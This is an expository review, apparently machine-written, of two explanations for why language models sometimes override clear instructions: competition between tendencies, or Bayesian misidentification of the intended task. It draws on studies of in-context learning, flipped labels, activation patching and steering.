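# Misidentified task or inner conflict: two accounts of why language models override instructions

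## What an instruction override is, and two ways to explain it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People steer it by writing instructions in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model usually follows these instructions, but sometimes it gives the answer it would have given without them, even though they were clear and it is able to follow them. Two cases illustrate this.

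One example starts from Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which a newborn pair matures and then produces a new pair every month, so the totals run 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. A model that answered directly got this right, but a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, dismissed the literal reading as "trivial", took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

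In the other case, the prompt asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris" in the answer. The model could comply by replying "The city on the Seine" or by saying that the question has no answer without that word, but it often replies "Paris". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with this example and then examines such prohibitions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

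### What counts as an override

An instruction override occurs when a model can carry out an instruction but gives the familiar answer instead of the instructed one. The familiar answer is the one that training would lead the model to give without the instruction, such as the Fibonacci numbers or "Paris". Three other failures can look similar from the outside.

The model may be unable to do the task. If it translates "cat" into German and gets the German word wrong, it has followed the instruction but failed at the translation. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures these separately. Exact-match accuracy counts correct answers, while "instructional accuracy" counts answers of the right type, correct or not. Instructional accuracy would detect a model that answered in French, but it would miss the rabbit override, because the familiar answer and the instructed one are both numbers of rabbits.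 In that case, the better evidence that the model can do the task is that the altered puzzle is so much easier than the original. Near misses also count as inability. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a model that had to write sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Its counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. The model attempted the pattern and got it slightly wrong, but it did not replace the instructed answer with a familiar one.

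The model may instead misread the instruction. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) notes that models given an ambiguous prompt tend to assume one reading without asking for clarification, and such an error is partly due to the prompt. To screen out misreadings, Jang and colleagues had a second model judge whether the early part of each solution reflected the altered conditions, then computed accuracy over the solutions that passed. This screen is rough. In the rabbit case, the model considers the literal condition and then replaces it, so a judge could reasonably pass or fail the solution.

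Finally, the model may decline. A refusal delivers neither the familiar answer nor, as a rule, the instructed one. (The Paris prompt is an exception, since declining to name the city is one way to comply.)

Suspected overrides also occur beyond these two prompts. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains further tests with simplified classic puzzles. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, has 1,012 questions whose instructions go against ordinary practice, such as writing code without comments, giving advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answering an easy question wrongly. In September 2025 the best model on the English questions, OpenAI's o3, scored about 76 out of 100 and the weakest about 30. These totals do not separate overrides from other failures, and developers have released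 stronger models since. The problem also appears when models act instead of answering questions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites an experiment in which Xu and colleagues changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict familiar physics, and language models kept acting on the familiar rules.

### How a model gets from prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total at one token position is called the residual stream.

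Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, bring in information from other positions, though never from later ones. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on one position at a time. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the passage through layer $l$ at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big),$$

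where $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ stands for the residual streams at all positions up to and including $i$. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into the next-token distribution:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "Paris" is two points higher than that of "Lyon", "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other tokens score. Since the components add their contributions to one running total, one component can literally raise a word's logit while another lowers it. The model picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

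Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. The crudest way to do that would be to count how often "dog" and how often "cat" follows "The best pet is a". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who give this example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that real models go well beyond counting and form internal features that respond to the same thing under many descriptions. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning on example answers and by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A familiar answer can come from either stage. The tendency to answer "Paris" comes from pretraining. Bullet points that keep appearing in answers to prompts that forbid them more likely come from post-training. *Inverse IFEval* traces such habits to annotators who write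 example answers in standard formats, and calls the result "cognitive inertia".

A prompt can specify a task without stating it. Given "hello → hallo; please → bitte; dog → Hund; cat →", a capable model supplies the German for "cat". This is called in-context learning. The task comes entirely from the prompt, and the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, don't change. The worked pairs are called demonstrations. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, divides the process into two steps. The model forms a task representation, an internal encoding of what it has to do, and then executes that task on the new input.

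Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal states matter for a model's output. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and stores the activations from the first. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one chosen layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour in that context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers can learn more from patching than from reading activations, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

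### The two accounts

The conflict account makes three claims about an override.

1. The model has registered the instructed task as the thing to do.
2. At the same moment a rival tendency, toward the familiar answer, is active.
3. Both act on the output, and their relative strength decides it. In an override the rival is stronger.

In Rana's version, two pressures oppose each other. "Semantic pressure" toward the forbidden word reflects what the model learned in training and exists before any prohibition. "Constraint pressure" comes from the prohibition and works against the word. Jang and colleagues take a similar view of puzzles, defining reasoning rigidity as a model overriding conditions it has fully understood.

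The misidentification account replaces these with three others.

1. From the whole prompt, the model infers a latent task: the unstated rule, task or kind of text that would have produced that prompt.
2. In an override, the inferred task is not the instructed one.
3. The output suits the inferred task, and would be correct if that had been the task.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* gives an informal version of the misidentification account, in which a model that breaks a constraint is not disobeying on purpose but "drifts toward an inferred objective" that differs from the user's. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives a formal version, which divides the system into a prompt interpreter and a base solver. The interpreter turns the prompt into a probability distribution over latent tasks, and the solver answers accordingly. When the interpreter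 identifies the task perfectly, the solver behaves as if it had observed the task directly. Errors can arise when, for example, the prompt contains too little information about the task or the system loses information that the prompt did contain. The first explanation hardly applies to an override, because the prompt states the instruction explicitly. Anyone who holds the misidentification account must therefore explain why a plain instruction failed to determine the task.

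### The rabbits and "Paris" under each account

The rabbit example is easy to explain this way. Nearly everything in the prompt matches a famous puzzle, except for one adjective, so the model infers that it has been given that puzzle, perhaps with a mistake in the wording. In the original puzzle, newborn rabbits are infertile for a while, so "temporarily" is a sensible correction, and the Fibonacci numbers are the right answer to the corrected problem.

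A defender of the conflict account would point out that the same chain of reasoning mentions the literal condition, if only to dismiss it as trivial, so the model had registered what the prompt demanded. On this reading, a well-practised solution was also active and proved stronger, and changing the adjective only made the problem match the solution that had already prevailed. Jang and colleagues lean towards this view. The written steps alone cannot decide between the two readings, but they fit misidentification slightly better, because the model writes down a different problem before solving it.

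With "Paris", by contrast, the question makes the word very probable, and the model says it when the prohibition doesn't lower that probability enough. In about 40 per cent of the failures that Rana analysed, the prohibition had lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, while in 27 per cent it had raised it. A possible explanation for the rise within the conflict account is that the instruction may strengthen the tendency to say the word, since, according to *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), a model has to activate a representation of X to follow the instruction "do not mention X".

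On the misidentification account, the model treats the prompt as an ordinary geography question, to which "Paris" is correct, and does not count the prohibition as part of the task. This is possible, but unlike the rabbit example, this prompt has no famous text behind it that would make the prohibition look like a misprint. The partial drop in probability also needs explaining. Perhaps the model divides its probability among several candidate tasks.

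### Whether the model registered the instructed task

In both accounts, training made the familiar answer likely, and the instruction entered the model as tokens and changed some of its activations. They differ chiefly over whether the model had identified the instructed task as the task to perform. Showing that a rival answer is active does little to settle this. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, found that a redefined word's usual associate can draw support away from the instructed answer even when the instructed answer still ranks higher.

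The two accounts differ in substance only if "registered" is defined fairly strictly. A model that continues a novel in which a sergeant shouts "Halt!" represents the order, and can repeat it, without having halting as its task. In the same way, the model could represent "permanently infertile" in its residual stream while solving the textbook puzzle. The conflict account also requires an internal state that would produce the instructed behaviour if no competing state prevented it. Activation patching can in principle test for such a state.

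*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) makes a closely related distinction, for models that take images as well as text, between "False Task Recognition" and "Correct Task Recognition but False Answer". In its example of the second error, the model appears to recognise that the task is to find the odd shape out, but its attention goes to a triangle when the outlier is a square. So a model can apparently identify the right task and still answer wrongly. This error is not a case of conflict, though, because nothing familiar competed with the square.

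The difference between the two accounts may also be a matter of degree. Yang and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs, when translated into vocabulary, correspond to words for the task ("opposite" when the task is to give antonyms). These heads were less active on prompts that the model got wrong. On one such prompt, the correct answer was Dodge, the producer of the Bluesmobile, but the model named the film in which the car appears, *The Blues Brothers*. It seems to have registered the task only weakly. When the researchers strengthened the heads' activity, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly, as the conflict account would predict if the instruction was present but weak. In other failures, ambiguous examples triggered a competing task, such as naming a product's country instead of its producer, which looks more like misidentification.

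So different overrides may well have different explanations, even within one model. The scores in *Inverse IFEval* are further, tentative evidence of this. On instructions to give a deliberately wrong answer, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length scored 58 and the version that answers directly scored 22. On the benchmark's "question correction" items, the reasoning version scored 6 and the direct version scored 35. If a single mechanism caused all these failures, one would expect longer reasoning to help with both or hurt with both. However, the two versions also differ in their post-training, which may account for part of the gap.

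## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

The misidentification account has to explain how a model can be given a clear instruction and still infer a different task. This can happen under the Bayesian theory of in-context learning, because an instruction is only evidence about which task the text calls for, and a strong prior can outweigh good evidence. The prior is the probability of a latent task before considering the evidence in the prompt, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The theory was first developed to explain learning from demonstrations, so applying it to instructions requires some care.

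### Why predicting documents requires guessing their kind

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why GPT-3 can learn from lists of examples in its prompt, even though nobody trained it to do so and ordinary documents rarely look like such lists. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

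Their explanation uses a simplified picture of pretraining, in which each document arises in two steps. A latent concept $\theta$ is first drawn at random from a prior $p(\theta)$, and the concept then generates the text. A concept here is a set of regularities that holds throughout a document. Biographies on Wikipedia, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. In the mathematics, the concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps between unobserved states and emits a token from each one. The probability of a whole document is an average over concepts:

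$$p(o_1,\ldots,o_T)=\int p(o_1,\ldots,o_T\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The training data contain no labels for the concepts, but a model has to estimate them to predict the documents well. After "Marie Curie was", a biography is likely to give her nationality, while a chemistry textbook might continue with "the first to isolate radium". Since one concept governs the whole document, earlier sentences help predict later ones, and training on next-token prediction rewards a model for using them.

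Given a prompt, a model that has learned this distribution makes the same calculation:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta.$$

The first factor is the prediction the model would make if it knew the concept. The second is the posterior, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. So the model averages its predictions under all the concepts, giving more weight to concepts that have a high prior and are likely to produce this prompt. In this theory, the model uses the examples to select among tasks it already knows, not to learn anything new.

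### When the examples select the right concept

Call the concept behind the examples $\theta^*$, and let $S_n$ be the $n$ examples and $x$ the new input. A rival concept's standing depends on how well it explains the prompt compared with $\theta^*$:

$$\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}=\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big),$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If it settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. A rival that makes each example half as likely has lost a factor of 1,024 after ten examples.

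The difficulty is that the prompt is an odd document under every concept. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could by accident favour the wrong concept. The theorem therefore requires a condition called distinguishability. For every rival $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and $KL_j$ measures how far the rival's predictions for the $j$-th token depart from the prompt's true distribution. The terms on the right bound how much the starts of examples and the separators between them can mislead the model. If the condition holds, the model's top answer becomes the best possible answer for the task as $n$ goes to infinity. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because every token, including those in the inputs, carries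 information about the concept. Any rivals that fail the condition must make predictions close to those of $\theta^*$, and under further assumptions the error they cause shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

The proof also assumes that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly, that $\theta^*$ was among the pretraining concepts, and that no separator strongly favours one concept. In a typical override prompt, the instruction may be a single sentence, so a guarantee about unlimited examples doesn't apply. The rest of the prompt may also be evidence for the familiar task, as in the altered rabbit puzzle.

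To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, drawn from an even mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. The prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each, and accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. When the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the documents had random transitions, so that they contained every pair of tokens but no lasting concept. In some settings, the first few examples made accuracy worse than no examples at all, but adding more reversed the drop. The researchers suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format causes the initial drop.

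The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. If language models have the same limitation, they cannot infer a task that was absent from their training. But this can't explain an override, which by definition involves a task the model can do. Under the theory, overrides must come from a low prior for that task or from weak or misleading evidence.

### From tasks to texts and speakers

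In the formula, $\theta$ can also represent things other than tasks. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained on many people's writing learns to infer some of the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the preceding text, and continues it accordingly. A model might therefore override an instruction because it inferred the wrong things about the writer. For example, a puzzle with one altered condition could come from an examiner who changed it deliberately or from someone who mistyped it. The model should solve the puzzle as written in the first case and the original puzzle in the second.

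Some evidence suggests that models keep estimates of what kind of text they are reading. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a story after each sentence and asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening it was so far. The ratings followed the plot, with happiness falling when the hero dropped into a hole and recovering after a rescue. Linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, recovered the ratings from the model's internal state while it processed the story without the question. Changing the activations along suitable directions also changed the later ratings, so the model was using this information. However, mood and genre are quite different from authorship, so the argument about authors needs more direct support.

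### An override in numbers

Suppose a prompt leaves the model with two candidate tasks, "follow the stated rule" and "continue the familiar text". The numbers here are invented. Before the instruction counts, the odds are 1 to 20 in favour of the familiar text. The instruction is 15 times likelier to appear if the first task is the right one. It isn't infinitely likelier, because familiar texts also contain misprints, asides and quoted orders. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

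$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{instruction})=\frac{1\times15}{1\times15+20}=\frac{15}{35}\approx0.43.$$

The instruction has raised the probability of the right task about ninefold, but the familiar task is still more likely. If the prompt adds another cue, such as a remark that the change is deliberate, and that cue is four times more likely under the stated rule than under the familiar one, the right task becomes more likely.

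| Evidence so far | Weight of "follow the stated rule" | Weight of "continue the familiar text" | Probability of the stated rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the instruction | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Instruction (ratio 15) | 15 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Further cue (ratio 4) | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |

On this theory, a model can take full account of an instruction and still override it. The example also suggests why rewording a prompt might help even when the original wording was clear. But the ratios multiply like this only if the cues are independent given the task. Repeating the same instruction would contribute a factor of less than 15 the second time, because a text that contains an order once is fairly likely to repeat it.

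When the instructed task has a posterior probability of 0.43, the model's output depends on how it uses the posterior. Suppose each task makes its own answer certain. Under the averaging formula, the instructed answer has a probability of 0.43 and would appear in 43 per cent of samples, although a system that always outputs the most likely answer would give the familiar one every time. If the model instead commits to the most probable task, which statisticians call model selection, the familiar answer would appear in every sample.

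Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argued that models select one hypothesis rather than average over several. They gave GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With little context, the model produced random-looking flips. With more, it switched sharply to repeating the pattern, whereas the researchers expected averaging to produce a gradual change. But averaging can also produce a steep S-shaped curve if each flip carries enough evidence, so the sharp switch is weaker evidence for selection than it appears.

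### What happens when the labels are wrong

Researchers first tested these ideas on models from the GPT-3 period by changing the labels in demonstrations. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations of tasks such as sentiment classification, using up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Performance fell more when they replaced the example inputs with unrelated text (3 to 16 points in most setups) or used random English words as labels (5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly).

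In the Bayesian explanation, the models used the demonstrations mainly to identify which known task to perform. A review followed by "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment classification even when the label is wrong. Random labels are evidence against that task, but it can still have the highest posterior probability if no other well-known task fits them better.

Flipped labels are a harder test because they consistently support a different mapping. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed all the labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score far below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31 per cent, but their instruction-tuned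 versions, fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below chance.

When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the instruction-tuned models learned from demonstrations better than the untuned ones. Tuning had made them better at picking up a new mapping but less likely to apply it to words like "positive", whose ordinary meaning contradicted it. In Bayesian terms, tuning seems to have raised the prior probability of the ordinary labelling task.

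Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a known task from the demonstrations and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. Task learning is picking up a mapping that the model did not learn in pretraining. They isolated recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with abstract symbols. Recognition alone gave respectable accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. Xie and colleagues' theory fits recognition best, since it describes a model selecting from a fixed set of concepts. The theory can account for flipped labels only if that set already includes something like "give the opposite label".

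*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) later reported that fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow flipped labels, even though the fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels. So resistance to flipping depends on post-training as well as on model size.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on about 52 per cent of sentiment items. One flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy on these tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. This would be expected if the model gradually accumulated evidence, but a confused model could also score near half on a two-way choice. Krishna Kumar concludes that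 small models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about overrides. Krishna Kumar's prompts, for example, began with an instruction to classify a review's sentiment, which the flipped demonstrations then contradicted. A model that kept giving true labels was following the instruction as written. The results show that familiar mappings are hard to displace with contrary evidence in the prompt, but that evidence came from examples rather than instructions.

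### Demonstrations as evidence and steering as a changed prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed quantitative model in this tradition in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a preprint from November 2025, revised in March 2026. They combine demonstrations with activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They made each steering vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

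Their main data are yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The questions concern five personas that post-training normally suppresses: three undesirable personality types and two bleak outlooks on life. In up to 128 earlier exchanges, the assistant answers in character. The persona is a hidden speaker, and the model has to infer from these exchanges whether it is continuing that speaker or its usual assistant self.

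Let $c$ be the persona and $c'$ everything else. With $N$ demonstrations and a steering vector of strength $m$, the model of belief is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ stands for the prior, and $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the evidence from the demonstrations. Steering adds $a\,m$ whatever the prompt contains, so the researchers treat it as a change in the prior. The probability of an in-character answer is $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the right-hand side of the equation. This probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the first demonstrations have little visible effect, later ones change behaviour quickly, and further ones add little.

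Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed such curves closely. Steering toward the persona reduced the number of demonstrations the model needed, and steering away increased it. The researchers fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ for each persona, leaving out some steering strengths, and then predicted behaviour at the strengths they had left out. The average correlation with the observed probabilities was 0.98. They also predicted the crossover point, where the persona becomes more probable than the alternative:

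$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured crossovers. Two other models of similar size were also tested, and a task with rearranged sentiment labels gave similar results.

The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because "held out" means unseen steering strengths for the same persona and model, and a smooth curve with four adjustable numbers will often fill such gaps well. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Steering worked only at moderate strengths and usually in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct. The most informative result is that the effects of steering and demonstrations add together. Within the tested range, a given amount of steering could replace a predictable number of demonstrations,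 as expected if both acted on the same estimate of who is speaking.

If overrides follow the same pattern, a model could keep giving a familiar answer despite much contrary evidence, then switch abruptly. A prompt that fails nearly every time might need only a little more evidence to work.

### Objections to calling this Bayesian

The exponent $\alpha$ in the belief dynamics equation is a difficulty for the inference account. If the demonstrations are independent given the concept, each should add the same amount to the log odds. In practice later demonstrations add less, so *Belief Dynamics* uses $\alpha$ to discount them, which simple Bayesian updating does not require. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations. A defender can reply that the demonstrations are not independent. A hundred similar questions answered in the same voice repeat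 much of the same information, and a Bayesian who allowed for the overlap would discount them too. But *Belief Dynamics* fits the size of the discount to the data, so the good fit doesn't show that models discount for this reason.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, made a more fundamental objection. They studied data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property:

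$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k>0.$$

Given the observations $z_{1:n}$, the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later item, averaged over the possible items in between. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.60 and then generates one flip itself. Its forecast of heads for the following flip becomes 0.62 if the generated flip is heads and 0.57 if it is tails. The average is $0.60\times0.62+0.40\times0.57=0.60$, so the property holds for that step. If the average were not 0.60, data the model generated itself would have changed its forecast on average.

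Falck and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more frequent when the models generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on a simple medical task written in words. As the models saw more coin flips, uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than in a Bayesian reference model. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

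Some later results suggest that the violations can be brief. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, which violated the property slightly for a few steps before satisfying it. A small early violation is therefore a poor reason to rule out a Bayesian description, but this does not account for the failures that Falck and colleagues found on longer runs.

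*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same test to reasoning by measuring whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will move. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict this, because only new evidence should move it. A positive relation would mean that the model tends to become more confident in what it already believed as it reasons, which is one way to describe the reasoning model that turned permanent infertility into a temporary condition.

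Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the models fail the test but dispute how much this matters. An exact Bayesian would make the same forecast from the same observations in any order, while language models are sensitive to order, so they can't be computing an exact posterior. A model can still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian, and its excess loss, in bits per prediction, measures how far it falls short. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's excess loss was about 0.02 bits for a process with two outcomes and about 0.04 for one with four. For comparison, the loss from predicting a fair coin flip is one bit. The model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the simple frequencies of past outcomes, especially after few observations.

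These losses are small, but the tasks were simple and artificial, and the researchers, most of whom work at a company called Hassana Labs, adjusted the probabilities slightly before scoring so that none were close to zero. Their narrower argument is sound, because a model can fail an exact test and still be close to Bayesian.

The martingale results have limited bearing on overrides. This version of the test assumes interchangeable observations, so it does not directly apply to an instruction followed by a puzzle, where the order is part of the meaning. The misidentification account is also compatible with inexact inference, since a model that weighs evidence badly is, if anything, more likely to infer the wrong task.

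A bigger problem for the account is that a network could behave as if it had computed a posterior without representing any candidate tasks. It could map prompts to roughly the right probabilities, much as a ball player can reach the right spot without calculating a trajectory. If so, "the model inferred the wrong task" would summarise its outputs without explaining them. The account is an explanation only if the model has an internal state that represents the inferred task and affects the answer. The steering results suggest that models have something like this for personas. Task vectors and function vectors, which are activations that make a model perform a task when inserted into another prompt, are candidates for representations of tasks.

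## Why weighing evidence and competing tendencies can look the same

A model that weighs the evidence for two tasks and a model in which two tendencies compete can follow exactly the same equation. Most of the obvious patterns in a model's outputs when it overrides instructions therefore fit both accounts, and only some less obvious ones could tell the two apart.

### One sum with two readings

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Write $A$ for the instructed task and $B$ for the familiar one:

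$$\log\frac{p(A\mid\text{prompt})}{p(B\mid\text{prompt})}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid A)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid B)}.$$

In the invented example above, the prior odds were 1 to 20 and the instruction was 15 times likelier under the instructed task. With natural logarithms, the sum is

$$-3.00+2.71=-0.29,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.43 for the instructed task.

A conflict theorist can read the same sum as a conflict between a habit and a weaker instruction. The habit favors the familiar answer with a strength of 3.00, and the instruction favors the instructed answer with a strength of 2.71. If these strengths are contributions to the answers' logits, softmax converts the difference of 0.29 into the same probability of 0.43 for the instructed answer.

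The match extends beyond these numbers. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, points out that a network unit with a logistic or softmax output computes an exact Bayesian posterior if its bias and connection weights equal the logarithms of the right probabilities. A built-in bias toward one answer can thus be both a habit and a log prior. With other biases and weights, the units still compete but no longer compute a posterior. McClelland's early model of letter perception, in which units for letters and words influenced one another, failed to fit some data that simple Bayesian models fitted easily.

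Theorists also differ over which term of the sum contains the instruction. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) treats it as evidence. Its formula multiplies the probability of the instruction under a task by the probabilities of the query and of each demonstration, so each adds one term to the log odds. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses the same product but counts exact copies of an instruction once, while independently written paraphrases each add a term. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) puts the instruction in the prior instead. The total is the same either way, as long as the instruction is counted only once.

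Suppose the instruction stays the same and the strength of the habit varies. With an evidence ratio of 15, the model overrides the instruction in 25 per cent of samples when the prior odds for the familiar task are 5 to 1, in 57 per cent when they are 20 to 1, and in 84 per cent when they are 80 to 1. Both accounts predict this smooth rise, so neither the logistic curve that Rana fitted to forbidden words nor the similar curves for personas favour one account over the other. The effect of steering doesn't distinguish them either. Bigelow and colleagues treated it as a changed prior, but a constant push toward one answer would shift the log odds in the same way.

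### When an ideal reasoner follows an instruction only partly

Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which pure inference looks like a weak instruction competing with a default. The task is to predict a number from five inputs, each multiplied by a hidden weight. A description in the prompt estimates the weights, but with probability $1-p$ the description belongs to a different task. Before any demonstrations, the predictor with the lowest expected squared error multiplies the prediction implied by the description by $p$. When $p$ is 0.9, its answer is nine tenths of the way from the default of zero to the implied prediction.

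Small transformers trained on such data learned this discount. Networks that had seen a relevant description nine times out of ten gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was relevant. They had learned how often descriptions apply, but an observer who saw only those tests might conclude that some other tendency was counteracting the description.

Doubt about whether a description applies to the task also limits how much a more detailed instruction can help. For a fully reliable description, a hundredfold increase in precision raised its value from about 6 demonstrations to 106. With a one-in-ten chance that the description was about the wrong task, the same increase raised its value only from 4.1 demonstrations to 4.7, because more detail doesn't show whether the description applies. On the misidentification account, this is one possible reason a plain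 instruction can fail. Demonstrations that agree with the description remove much of the doubt.

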